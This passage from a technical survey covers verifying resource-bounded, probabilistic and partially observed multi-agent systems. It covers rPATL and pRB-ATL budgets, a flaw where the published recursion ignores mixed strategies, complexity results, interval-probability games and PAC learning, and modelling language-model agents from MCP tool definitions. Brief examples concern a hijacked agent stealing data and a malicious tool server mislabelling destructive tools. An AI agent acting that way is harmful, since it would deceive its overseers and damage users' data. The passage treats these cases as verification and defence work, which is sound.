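The last check took four hours. The game for 13 agents has only 20 states. With 27 possible amounts of electricity and 14 of water, there are 7,560 combinations of state and budget. The reported state count of 861,902 is about 114 times that, so it apparently counts the same combinations again in successive rounds of the computation.

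Most of the computation comes from the joint actions. When each of 13 agents either acts or idles, there are 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 combinations in a state, and each further agent doubles the number. But the agents in this model are alike, and resource use and probabilities depend only on how many of them act. A model that recorded just this number would need 14 joint actions for the full coalition instead of 8,192. The running times therefore reflect the listing of every combination more than the budgets.

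### What the stated running time covers

Nguyen and Rakib state that the algorithm takes time O(|φ|<sup>3r+1</sup> · |S|<sup>3</sup>), where |φ| is the length of the formula, |S| the size of the model and r the number of resource types. Numbers are written in unary, so a budget of 1,000 adds 1,000 symbols to the formula's length. Doubling the budget can multiply the time by up to 16 with one resource and by up to 1,024 with three. In the 2019 paper, the exponent of |φ| was 3r + 4 because the algorithm put all the step counts into one large system of equations. The later version handles them one at a time.

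The proof uses at most |φ|<sup>r</sup> · |S| unknowns for each part of the formula and applies the standard cubic time bound for solving that many linear equations. But equations with a maximum and a minimum are not linear, and the proof leaves out the number of times the program must repeat the computation for an "until" without a step limit. If the bound held for exact answers, it would also hold for unlimited budgets and would give a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games, which nobody has found. It is safer to read the bound as the time needed to solve one linear system.

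Formulas with a step limit avoid this problem. The program makes one backward pass per step, and each pass looks at every transition once for each possible budget. The work is therefore roughly the number of steps times the number of transitions times the number of possible budgets, which is well within the stated bound.

### A gap between the definition and the algorithm

The definition allows agents to randomise, but the recursion takes its maximum and minimum over single actions. Suppose the auditor who can inspect one of two channels has one credit, each inspection costs one credit, and an idle auditor catches nothing. The recursion returns max(min(0.9, 0.2), min(0.4, 0.7), 0) = 0.4. Since one credit covers either inspection, the definition allows the auditor to use its best mixed strategy, which guarantees 0.55. The formula ⟨⟨auditor<sup>1</sup>⟩⟩P≥0.5[X *caught*] is therefore true,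 but the algorithm rejects it.

The error is in the proof of correctness, where Nguyen and Rakib replace the best result over all strategies with a maximum over actions, on the ground that the model is finite. Even a finite set of actions allows infinitely many probability distributions over them, and when both sides choose at the same time, the best distribution can do better than any single action.

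The gap also affects the firefighter results. Consider again the single agent that wants "medium damage". Its chances after the first step, if both agents then play as well as they can, follow from the published probabilities:

| | Agent 2 senses | Agent 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 senses | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Agent 1 idles | 0.165 | 0 |

The best single action gives agent 1 the reported 0.057, but sensing with probability 0.60 and otherwise idling gives it 0.100 whatever agent 2 does. Randomizing also raises the published 0.0385 for "high damage" to about 0.067. The "low damage" figures are correct because the opponent's most harmful reply is always to idle, so agent 1 gains nothing by randomizing. The caller and the reviewer also gain nothing by randomizing, so all the values computed for them above remain correct.

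Restricting the coalition to single actions can only make it look weaker. If the algorithm finds that a coalition can reach a goal with probability at least v, that result is therefore correct apart from rounding, but a finding that it cannot may be wrong. Similarly, for limits on harm, once the iteration has converged, the algorithm may overstate the harm a coalition has to accept but does not understate it.

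A "not" in front of the coalition reverses this. A security engineer might want to show that a hijacked agent with a budget of b cannot steal data with probability 0.5 or more:

¬⟨⟨hijacked<sup>b</sup>⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F *stolen*]

Here the algorithm can accept a false formula. If the hijacked agent were in the auditor's position, the program would report a worst case of 0.4 and accept the formula, even though a randomising attacker achieves 0.55.

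For a coalition of one agent, the auditor's linear program corrects the recursion. The model checker solves it for a matrix at each combination of state, budget and steps. The matrix has one row for each action m whose cost is within the budget, as the definition of a b-bounded strategy requires, and one column for each reply m′. Its entries are the sums in the recursion, with cost(m) already subtracted from the budget. For a limit on harm, the linear program minimises the worst case instead.

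With this repair, the logic also captures the benefit of having enough budget to randomize. Suppose that inspecting channel 1 takes two credits and inspecting channel 2 takes one. An auditor with one credit can inspect only channel 2 and guarantees 0.4. With two credits, it can randomize between the channels and guarantee 0.55. The published recursion gives 0.4 for both budgets.

For larger coalitions, the linear program assumes that the members share a random draw, which the definition does not allow. For the two auditors who must both inspect the right channel, it gives 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25. The published recursion gives 0, since the opponent can avoid any fixed choice. In general, the true value lies between the results of the recursion and the linear program.

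*Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) calls the best independent strategies of such a team a team-maxmin equilibrium. According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), finding this equilibrium is FNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding solutions to any problem in NP. Even approximating its value is hard in general.

### Average spending is a different question

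rPATL limits expected cost, and the two kinds of limit can recommend different plans. A caller that retries plain calls until the task closes spends 1.33 credits on average, but it needs more than two credits with probability 0.25² = 0.0625. (That this equals the probability of harm on two credits is a coincidence.) The average by itself reveals little about such runs. From a mean of 1.33, one can conclude only that at most 44% of runs cost three credits or more.

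Suppose the pair has three credits and chooses the plan that uses the fewest credits on average to close the task. Reviewed calls use 2/0.81 = 2.47 credits on average, more than plain calls, so the pair will make plain calls and finish within the budget with probability 0.919. The plan found with pRB-ATL uses 2.19 credits on average but finishes within the budget with probability 0.933. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) makes the same point with an everyday example, in which someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average.

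Expected cost is the right measure when an organisation runs the task thousands of times and pays one bill at the end, but each run needs a limit when the task draws on a prepaid balance or a battery.

### Cost-bounded reachability

Cost-bounded reachability is a softer way to limit a single run. It is the highest probability of reaching the target at a total cost of at most B, and rPATL can express it with its cost-limited "until". A run that exceeds B counts as a failure, but the model still allows it. For a single decision-maker trying to reach a goal, the hard and soft limits give the same probability, since going over B cannot turn a failure into a success.

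Different strategies can achieve that probability. Under a soft limit of two credits, a caller that never stops retrying has the same 0.875 probability as one that stops after two calls. However, it spends more than two credits in 6.25% of runs, and its total probability of harm is 0.067 instead of 0.0625 because it continues after it has failed. The hard limit describes an account where the bank's interface refuses calls once the balance is zero. If the interface sends an invoice afterwards instead, only the soft limit applies.

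Haase and Kiefer study the complexity of such questions when costs and budgets are written in binary. For Markov decision processes, deciding whether some strategy keeps the cost within B with probability at least τ is EXP-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the process has no loops, and polynomial memory is enough for Markov chains, which have no choices. Haase and Kiefer assume that every strategy eventually reaches the target, which rules out a caller that idles forever.

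They also consider the reverse question, the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability. For the caller and the reviewer, the recursion gives four credits for a success probability of 0.95 and six for 0.98, while no budget is enough for 0.99. In general, a program can find the smallest budget by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets, provided it knows an upper limit. Haase and Kiefer give a formula for this limit. For closing the task with probability 0.95 by plain calls, it yields 98 credits, although three are enough. The estimate is crude, but searching a range of 98 this way takes only about seven checks.

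### Copying states for each balance

Without a tool for pRB-ATL, a user can encode the credit balance in the state. With five credits, *open* becomes six states, from "open with 5 left" to "open with 0 left", and an action is available only where the coalition has enough credits for it. The result is an ordinary concurrent stochastic game, which PRISM-games can check with rPATL. The matrix games that PRISM-games solves allow mixed strategies, so this method also closes the gap described above for a single agent. For larger coalitions, it assumes that the agents randomize using a shared draw.

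The copy for five credits already contains the answers for zero to four, since its state "open with 3 left" behaves exactly like a fresh start with three credits. Nguyen and Rakib's objection that every new budget requires a new model is therefore only partly true. A new copy is necessary when a formula names a different coalition, because different agents' spending then counts. Nguyen and Rakib's recursion also computes a value for the same combinations of state and balance, so its advantage is mainly convenience.

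Because spent credits never come back, a program does not need to hold all the copies of the game in memory at once. It can solve the game for a balance of 0, use those values to solve it for a balance of 1, and continue upwards. This also produces the values for smaller budgets, which are useful in themselves. *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP* (2020) presents a way to plot the intermediate results of such an algorithm to help people choose between plans.

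When budgets are too large for copying, a single decision-maker can use approximation. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal strategy that uses no randomisation and obeys the cost limit. The limit can apply to the average cost, to the total on almost every run, or to the running total at every moment. If rewards are never negative, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the permitted error. The approximation affects only how good the strategy is, not whether it obeys the limit, so the method suits budgets that are safety constraints.

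### Batteries that recharge

pRB-ATL only lets agents consume. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that can also refill. A consumption Markov decision process has one resource with a fixed capacity. Every action uses some of it, and certain reload states restore it to full, as when an electric car stops at a charging station. The agent must never run out on any run and must, with probability 1, visit a target state infinitely often. A later paper by Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues (2021), *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints*, also covers targets that the agent has to reach only once.

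Both problems take only polynomial time, even with the capacity in binary, so a battery of a million units is hardly more trouble than one of a thousand. Copying states would take a million copies. The algorithm instead computes one number per state, the smallest charge that suffices there:

1. It finds the minimum charge from which the agent can avoid running out forever.
2. It finds the minimum charge from which the agent can do this and also has some chance of reaching the target.
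3. It lets the agent try for the target, and if the attempt fails, sends it to recharge and try again. Since each attempt has a positive chance of success, repeated attempts succeed with probability 1.

The resulting strategy needs only a few thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries for the target if it has at least 10 units and otherwise heads for a reload state. Blahoudek and colleagues applied the method to a realistic model of an electric vehicle on the streets of Manhattan.

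The algorithm is fast because it solves a simpler problem, with no opponents and a target that must be reached with certainty in the long run. It never has to compare probabilities such as 0.93 and 0.97. The original caller can't meet this requirement with a battery of any size, because every call might end in harm.

The capacity also limits only spending between refills, not total spending. Suppose that a reviewed call uses two credits, succeeds with probability 0.80, otherwise leaves the task open, and never causes harm. With an account that holds two credits and refills after each failure, the pair finishes with probability 1 and the balance never falls below zero, but no fixed sum is certain to cover the refills. A pRB-ATL budget of six credits caps the total, and the pair then finishes with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if it reviews every call. The capacity is the limit that matters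 for a vehicle that can always recharge, but the total usually matters more for an agent spending someone else's money. In that case, a refilling account also needs a limit on the number of refills.

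## Partial observation, limited memory and uncertain probabilities

The algorithms for PATL and related logics assume that every agent sees the whole state, that a strategy may depend on the entire history, and that the model's probabilities are exact. An agent that sees less, remembers less or faces uncertain probabilities can guarantee less, and in some of these cases no algorithm can compute what it can still guarantee.

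### Situations that look alike

Suppose half of all payment requests are in euros and half in dollars, and the caller has to use the matching form. A caller that sees the currency can always choose correctly, but one that doesn't has to treat both kinds of request the same way, so it is right with probability 0.5, whether it always uses the same form or tosses a coin.

To model partial observation, the modeller gives each agent an observation function, which maps every state to what the agent sees there. States with the same observation must offer the agent the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by its available actions. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action, or the same probabilities of actions, whenever the agent has made the same observations. Coalition formulas then quantify only over uniform strategies.

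This leaves open whether the coalition has to know which strategy works. Suppose the request is in euros but the caller cannot see this. The formula ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩P≥1[X *correct*] is true in this state under Belardinelli and colleagues' definition, because the strategy "always use the euro form" is uniform and happens to succeed. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) uses a stricter definition for games without chance. The strategy must work from every state that a member of the coalition could confuse with the present one, which rules out lucky guesses. Under the looser definition, a modeller can avoid the problem by evaluating the formula one step earlier, before the currency is chosen at random, where the caller's value is 0.5.

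### Why remembering everything makes the problem undecidable

Alur and colleagues announced in 2002 that no algorithm can decide what a coalition can force if its members see only part of the state but remember all their observations. They relied on unpublished work by Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) supplied the missing proof, which needs only three agents and no randomness. Like the undecidability proof for RAL, it uses the halting problem. The machine is a Turing machine, a simple computer that moves a head along a tape of cells and rewrites one cell at a time. The proof stores the machine's data in runs that look alike to an agent instead of in resource balances.

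1. Each run of the game stands for one cell of the tape or for the gap between two neighbouring cells. Agent 3, the opponent, decides which. All the possible runs together describe the whole tape.
2. Agents 1 and 2 form the coalition, and each of them observes a single fact. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a cell's run from the run of the gap to its right. Agent 2 cannot distinguish that gap's run from the run of the next cell.
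3. When the head moves right, agent 1 has to announce the move in the run of the cell that the head is leaving. The gap's run looks the same to agent 1, so it makes the same announcement there. That forces agent 2 to announce the move in the gap's run, and therefore also in the next cell's run, where the head arrives. For moves to the left, the two agents swap roles.
4. A wrong announcement leads to an error state, and if the machine halts, no announcement is right. Agents 1 and 2 can therefore avoid the error state forever exactly if the machine never halts.

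The construction needs two partners who each see something the other does not. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem is decidable under hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next.

Restricting agents to hierarchical observations does not make verification decidable in general once the system is probabilistic. Even for a single agent, whose observations are trivially hierarchical, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability. Whether it can reach the target with probability 1 is decidable, but this takes exponential time.

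### Strategies with little memory

A strategy without memory picks one action for each possible observation, so a finite model has only finitely many pure memoryless strategies. Belardinelli and colleagues use this to check PATL:

1. Guess an action for each observation of each coalition member.
2. Delete from the model everything that the coalition would then never do.
3. Merge the other agents into one opponent, which leaves a Markov decision process.
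4. Check the formula there with the methods for PCTL.

The algorithm evaluates nested formulas from the inside out. The problem is Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, which means that a polynomial-time program that can call a solver for NP problems can solve it. ATL without probabilities has the same complexity. *I Would If I Could* (2026) adapts the procedure for ATL to formulas with updates that change which strategies are available. In the worst case, a program may still have to try every strategy, and a single agent with ten observations and three actions has 59,049 strategies.

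The opponent in step 3 sees the whole state and can remember everything. The guarantee therefore holds against outsiders who know more than the coalition, but it may be too pessimistic if they know as little as the coalition does.

The result covers only pure strategies for the coalition, which can be a serious restriction under partial observation. Suppose the bank returns orders submitted on the wrong form, and the caller cannot tell a returned order from a new one. A memoryless caller that always uses the euro form succeeds with probability 0.5. If it instead tosses a coin to choose the form each time, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

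Vester gives agents limited memory by representing each strategy as an automaton with k memory states. At each step, the automaton reads the current observation, picks an action and moves to its next memory state. With k = 1, the strategy is memoryless. For any fixed k, checking ATL remains Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete. If k may be any finite number, the problem is again undecidable for three or more agents, so the user has to choose a limit in advance.

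One bit of memory can change whether a formula holds. Suppose that the caller sees the currency when a request arrives, then waits in a queue and can no longer see it when filling in the form. The caller succeeds with probability 0.5 without memory, and with probability 1 if it has two memory states, "euros" and "dollars". The formula ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩P≥0.95[F *correct*] is therefore false for k = 1 and true for k = 2.

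What the agent stores matters more than how much it stores. Some logics let an agent remember its last few observations instead of running an automaton. If the wait lasts at least one step and ends with probability 0.5 after each step, a caller that remembers its last five observations succeeds with probability 0.94, and one that remembers ten with probability 0.998. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with this structure to prove that no fixed number of recent observations can replace the one bit, because the wait is sometimes longer than the agent can remember.

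### Short lists of rules

Berthon and colleagues' 2024 paper studies natural strategies, which are short lists of rules. These strategies can also randomise, because a rule may name a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. The rules' conditions mention only observable facts, so the definition already accounts for partial observation.

A condition can also be a pattern that the history has to match. For example, a caller can make exactly one call by following two rules: call if the history consists of the single state *open*, and otherwise idle. In the paper's voting example, a coercer first picks a voter at random and demands a vote. A later rule is to punish a voter who has received the demand and has not voted since. An automaton can carry out any such list of rules, but it may be exponentially larger than the list.

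The complexity depends mainly on whether the coalition may randomise:

| Setting | Strategies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, three or more agents | unlimited memory | undecidable |
| ATL, three or more agents | any finite memory | undecidable |
| ATL | fixed memory, pure | Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| PATL | no memory, pure | Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| PATL | natural, pure | Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
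| PATL | natural, randomised | exponential space |
| One agent and chance, reaching a target with a given probability | unlimited memory | undecidable |
| The same | fixed memory, pure | NP-complete |
| The same | fixed memory, randomised | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It arises here because the probabilities in a randomised strategy are unknowns, which the program has to multiply along a run.

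All these results give complexity as a function of the number of states. A short program can describe exponentially many states. Huang, Chen and Su classified memoryless ATL for such descriptions as NEXP-complete, and *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) revisits that claim.

HumanATL adds a budget to natural strategies. In *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025) give the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ two limits, k for the size of the coalition's rules and b for the total cost of its actions. The budget cannot be refilled. Checking takes polynomial time if k and b are fixed in advance and is Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete if they are part of the input. For rules that refer to the past, it takes polynomial space. Aruta and colleagues implemented the method in the model checker VITAMIN.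 In one of their formulas, a carrier and a drone with k = 2 and b = 5 must reach a rescue zone while staying more than 0.5 away from an adversary.

Formulas in HumanATL have degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which are not probabilities. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger. A degree of 0.7 might mean that a drone is certain to end up fairly safe, not that it has a 70% chance of being completely safe. Transitions in HumanATL involve no chance, so the logic cannot express a requirement such as "with probability at least 0.95".

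### Probabilities known only within intervals

The 5% risk of harm from a plain call might be an estimate from a limited number of tests. Suppose the tests show only that it lies between 0.03 and 0.07, while the probability of a retry is known to be 0.25. The probability of success in one call is then between 0.68 and 0.72. The table gives the results for a caller that gets no help from the reviewer. The last column shows the highest probability of success the caller can achieve while keeping the total risk of harm at or below 0.01.

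| Harm per call | Eventual success | Eventual harm | Success with harm limited to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.240 |
| 0.05 | 0.933 | 0.067 | 0.140 |
| 0.07 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.097 |

The caller can guarantee only the figures in the bottom row. Its guaranteed probability of success falls by 3%, from 0.933 to 0.907, without the limit on harm, and by 31% with it. Uncertainty about a small risk matters most when the requirement is about that risk. The formula ⟨⟨caller⟩⟩P≥0.93[F *done*] now fails the check, although it may well hold in the real system, where the probability could be as high as 0.960.

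For games with simultaneous choices, He and Parker compute such guarantees with robust value iteration. They add an imaginary player called nature, which picks the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the coalition. In each round, the value of a state becomes

V<sub>n+1</sub>(s) = val [ min<sub>P</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t) · V<sub>n</sub>(t) ]<sub>a,b</sub>

where P ranges over all the distributions that the intervals allow for the actions a and b in state s. The only difference from ordinary value iteration is the minimum.

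The minimum comes from setting every outcome to its lower bound, then giving the remaining probability to the worst outcome until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on. If all three probabilities of a plain call are uncertain by 0.02 in either direction, the lower bounds are 0.68 for *done*, 0.23 for a retry and 0.03 for *harm*, which leaves 0.06 to distribute. Of this, 0.04 goes to *harm*, which reaches its upper bound of 0.07, and 0.02 goes to the retry, which reaches 0.25. This is the same distribution as before, so the extra uncertainty about retries does not reduce the caller's guarantee of 0.907.

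He and Parker prove that, when the opponents are hostile, the value is the same whether nature chooses the probabilities first and the coalition adapts its strategy to them, or the coalition chooses first and nature responds. Their program can therefore compute the worst distribution once for each pair of actions in a round, instead of once for each pair of strategies. The order can matter in other settings, such as when agents see only part of the state.

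The method requires every possible transition to have a probability lower bound above zero, which is awkward for rare harms. If 100 test calls caused no harm, the natural interval for the risk starts at 0, so the modeller has to either declare harm impossible or invent a small positive lower bound.

### Equilibria that survive uncertainty

When agents have different goals, their strategies should remain an equilibrium whatever the true probabilities are. Such a robust equilibrium may not exist, even if there is an equilibrium for each set of exact probabilities. Suppose that an agent can choose a safe action that succeeds with probability 0.5 or a risky one that succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The safe action is better if the risky one's true probability is 0.4, and the risky action is better if it is 0.6, so no choice, randomised or not, is best in both cases.

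The algorithm by He and Parker first searches for equilibria in a game where nature minimises the agents' total payoff. These candidates may fail under other probabilities, since the probabilities that are worst for the total are not always those under which an agent gains most by switching strategy. A filter therefore computes, for each candidate and each agent, the most that the agent could gain by switching under any allowed probabilities. It keeps a candidate only if this gain is at most ε for both agents. If no candidate is left, the algorithm stops without an answer, as it did for two robots each minimising the expected cost of reaching a goal.

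For their experiments, He and Parker took existing models and widened nearly every uncertain probability by 0.01 in either direction. In the Aloha models they used 1/257 instead. The times are for a 3.2 GHz Apple M1 processor with 16 GB of memory:

| Model | Other agents | States | Exact probabilities (s) | Intervals (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on a 12×12 grid, success within 12 steps | hostile | 20,450 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
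| Network of service providers | hostile | 104,897 | 3,526 | 3,729 |
| Investors over 36 months | hostile | 1,398,441 | 855 | 1,012 |
| Aloha | hostile | 2,237,981 | 4,670 | 4,261 |
| Robots on a 12×12 grid, success within 12 steps | equilibrium | 20,450 | 8.6 | 2,896 |
| Users sharing a channel | equilibrium | 33,886 | 1,148 | 6,109 |
| Aloha with a deadline | equilibrium | 413,035 | 4.0 | 3,306 |

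Probability intervals at most double the time when opponents are hostile. They can also reduce it, because nature's choices bring the values of different states closer together, so the iteration needs fewer rounds. Computing equilibria with intervals can take several hundred times as long as without them.

Small uncertainties add up over a run. On the 12×12 grid, the probability that a robot can guarantee against a hostile opponent falls from 0.52 to 0.42, even though no single probability changes by more than 0.01. On a 4×4 grid with four steps, it falls only from 0.81 to 0.77.

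The published results for minimised costs should be treated with caution. Using intervals cannot lower the cost that a coalition can guarantee, because nature may still choose the original probabilities, yet the reported costs are lower. For example, the expected cost for a robot on the 12×12 grid is 13.15 with exact probabilities and 12.84 with intervals. This would happen if nature had helped the coalition, so these figures are not worst-case bounds.

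### All three difficulties at once

In their 2026 paper, Berthon and colleagues combine partial observation, bounded memory and uncertain probabilities, and allow the uncertainties to depend on each other. In their example, two companies discharge wastewater into a river. If only one company treats its water, normal quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x, where x is the same unknown value between 0 and 0.25. A company that treats its water can guarantee high quality after two steps with probability at least 0.375, the minimum of (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x). If each probability instead varied independently within its own interval, both could be 0.5, and the guarantee would fall to 0.25.

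The paper's complexity results are:

| Uncertainty | Reaching a target under every strategy, whole state visible | PATL with partial observation and bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability may be off by ε | polynomial time | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |
| A fixed number of unknowns like x | NP ∩ coNP | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> |
| Any number of unknowns | ∀ℝ | Σ<sub>3</sub><sup>ℝ</sup> |

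Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> contains the problems for which a program can guess a solution, here the coalition's automaton, and check it using an NP solver. ∀ℝ is the problem of deciding whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real numbers, and Σ<sub>3</sub><sup>ℝ</sup> allows statements of the form "there are numbers x such that for all numbers y there are numbers z". The Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> results apply to pure coalition strategies, and the bottom row also covers randomised ones.

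All the entries are upper bounds, so the true complexity could be lower. In the first two rows, uncertain probabilities add little complexity in theory, since Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> is only slightly above Δ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, the class for the memoryless problem with exact probabilities. Berthon and colleagues leave tools for such checks to future work.

In the first row, "every probability" includes those that are 0 or 1. With ε = 0.02, nature may therefore let even an idle caller cause harm with probability 0.02 per step, and may let the state *done* lead to harm as well. The caller then cannot guarantee any positive probability of avoiding harm forever. A modeller can keep the probabilities of 0 and 1 fixed by using explicit unknowns only for the probabilities that are in doubt.

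### Learning the probabilities from samples

Intervals are usually estimated from repeated trials. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives a method for two-player games whose probabilities are initially unknown. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the answer is within a chosen error ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.

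The method rests on a bound on how far observed frequencies can be from the true probabilities. After n trials of the same actions in the same state, the absolute errors of all the outcome probabilities add up, with probability at least 1 − δ, to no more than

√( (2/n) · ln((2<sup>|S|</sup> − 2)/δ) )

where |S| is the number of states. The caller's game has three states. With δ = 0.05, about 6,000 plain calls bring this total down to 0.04. Since the errors cancel out overall, no single probability is then off by more than 0.02, which gives the interval from 0.03 to 0.07 if 5% of the calls caused harm. For harm alone, a standard 95% interval of this width needs only about 460 calls, but it is approximate and ignores the other outcomes. The 6,000 calls would cause harm about 300 times, so they belong in a test environment.

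The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It computes the set of plausible distributions for each state and each combination of actions.
2. It looks for a joint strategy that is likely to reach a combination with too few trials, even under the worst plausible probabilities.
3. It runs this strategy and records the outcomes.
4. Once the sets are small enough, it solves the robust game and returns an approximate equilibrium, or reports that the true game has no exact one.

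"Small enough" means that the error in any expected payoff is at most ε/4. For a run of H steps with payoffs of at most R per step, this error is at most ½RH² times the total error in the probabilities. That bound is cautious. For a caller with three steps and a total error of 0.04, the bound on the error in the probability of success is 0.18, but the largest possible change is 0.026. Since the number of trials grows with the square of the required precision, overestimating the error sevenfold means running almost 50 times as many trials as necessary.

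Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of runs that the algorithm needs is at most proportional to

R² H⁴ |S|² |A| / (p ε²)

where |A| is the number of joint actions. The number p describes how hard the game is to explore. It is the probability with which the learner can be sure of reaching even the least accessible combination of state and actions. Doubling the number of steps can therefore require 16 times as many runs, and halving ε can require four times as many. In experiments on a small game, the number of runs grew with H to the power 3.94 and with 1/ε to the power 2.11, close to the theory. It grew more slowly than the bound in the number of states, with an exponent of 1.44.

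He and Parker tested the method on six small games. The table shows how many million runs it needed in four of them with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, compared with a learner that chose its actions at random:

| Game | Targeted exploration | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Safe vs. Risky | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| Traffic Merge | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Cyclic Preferences | 18.4 | 46.8 |
| Delayed Coordination | 43.0 | 730 |

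In separate tests with ε = 0.1, the learned strategies achieved the true equilibrium value in every game that had an equilibrium. The game Cyclic Preferences has none, and the algorithm reported this in all ten repetitions, but it may fail to detect that a game has no equilibrium. In a version of the snowball game, which has no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies, it returned an approximate one in which the player hides with probability 0.999.

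Millions of runs are practical in a simulator but rarely with real agents, and the learner has to control both players while it explores. It must also be given the set of possible outcomes from the start. If the model's author believes that a reviewed call can never cause harm, the learner sets the probability of harm there to zero, and no number of samples will change it.

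## Obtaining a checkable model of a language-model agent

He and Parker's learning method starts from a list of the possible states, actions and outcomes. For an agent built on a language model, somebody has to write that list first, and the natural starting point is the set of tools the agent can call.

### What a tool definition contains

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Under the protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a name and a schema that lists its arguments and their types. The caller's payment tool, for example, might take a payee, an amount and a currency. A tool usually also has a plain-language description, and it may have a schema for its results and annotations about its behaviour.

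The annotations include four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). If a hint is missing, the default is the more dangerous answer. A hint that is present is weak evidence unless the server is trustworthy, since a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

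This leaves most of the model for the modeller to supply:

| Part of the model | In the tool definition | What the modeller has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | tool names, argument types | which argument values count as different actions |
| States | nothing | the facts that matter, such as whether an order has been paid |
| Effects | hints at most | what each call changes |
| Probabilities | nothing | how often a call succeeds, fails or causes harm |
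| Costs | no field for them | credits, tokens and time per call |
| The agent's choices | nothing | what the language model does in each state |
| Other agents | nothing | who else can change the same data, and what each agent sees |

We can estimate some of the probabilities from logs. Each result can carry an error flag, so we can count flags to estimate the caller's 0.25 probability of a retry. But a payment to the wrong account looks like a success in the logs, so somebody has to examine completed payments to separate the 0.70 probability of success from the 0.05 probability of harm.

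The caller's model also assumes that a failed call changes nothing. If the connection breaks after the bank has accepted an order, a retry makes the payment a second time. The hint about repeated calls shows whether this could happen, but not how often.

The language model has to keep some of the state itself. The protocol has no sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping basket, for example, returns an identifier for it that the model must include in every later call. If the model loses the identifier, the basket still exists but the agent can no longer use it.

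### Asking for an action in every state

If the modeller already knows the rules of the environment, only the agent's choices are missing. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, obtain them by asking the language model directly. They start from a Markov decision process and build a Markov chain:

1. A program describes the current state in a text prompt, together with the task and the permitted actions.
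2. The language model answers, and a parser extracts the action. If the answer contains no valid action, the parser uses a default or reports an error.
3. The program adds every state to which this action can lead, with its probability, and repeats the procedure there.
4. When no new states appear, Storm checks the resulting chain against a PCTL formula.

The method visits only states that the agent can reach. Gross and colleagues tried it with five small open language models on three tasks. A taxi must reach a gas station before its tank is empty. An agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, on ice so slippery that only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. A trader must increase its capital without going bankrupt. The table shows the probability of failure, with a conventional reinforcement-learning agent for comparison:

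| Agent | Taxi runs out of fuel | Fall into the water | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which fits an agent that always chooses "up" and slides along the top row. It never falls in but never reaches the goal, which is at least six moves away. The models tested are far weaker than current ones, so the study is better evidence that the method works than of what language models can do.

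The method requires the language model to always give the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensure by fixing the random seed. In normal use the answers vary. For example, if the reviewer is a language model that checks each call with probability 0.9, a caller that keeps calling causes harm with probability 0.017. With a fixed seed, the reviewer either always checks in the state *open* or never does, so Storm returns 0.012 or 0.067. To get 0.017, the modeller would have to query the reviewer many times with different seeds to estimate the 0.9 probability of a check.

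The prompt's wording is also part of the system under test. If an engineer rephrases it, the answers may change and the old chain no longer applies.

### Writing the strategy into a small network

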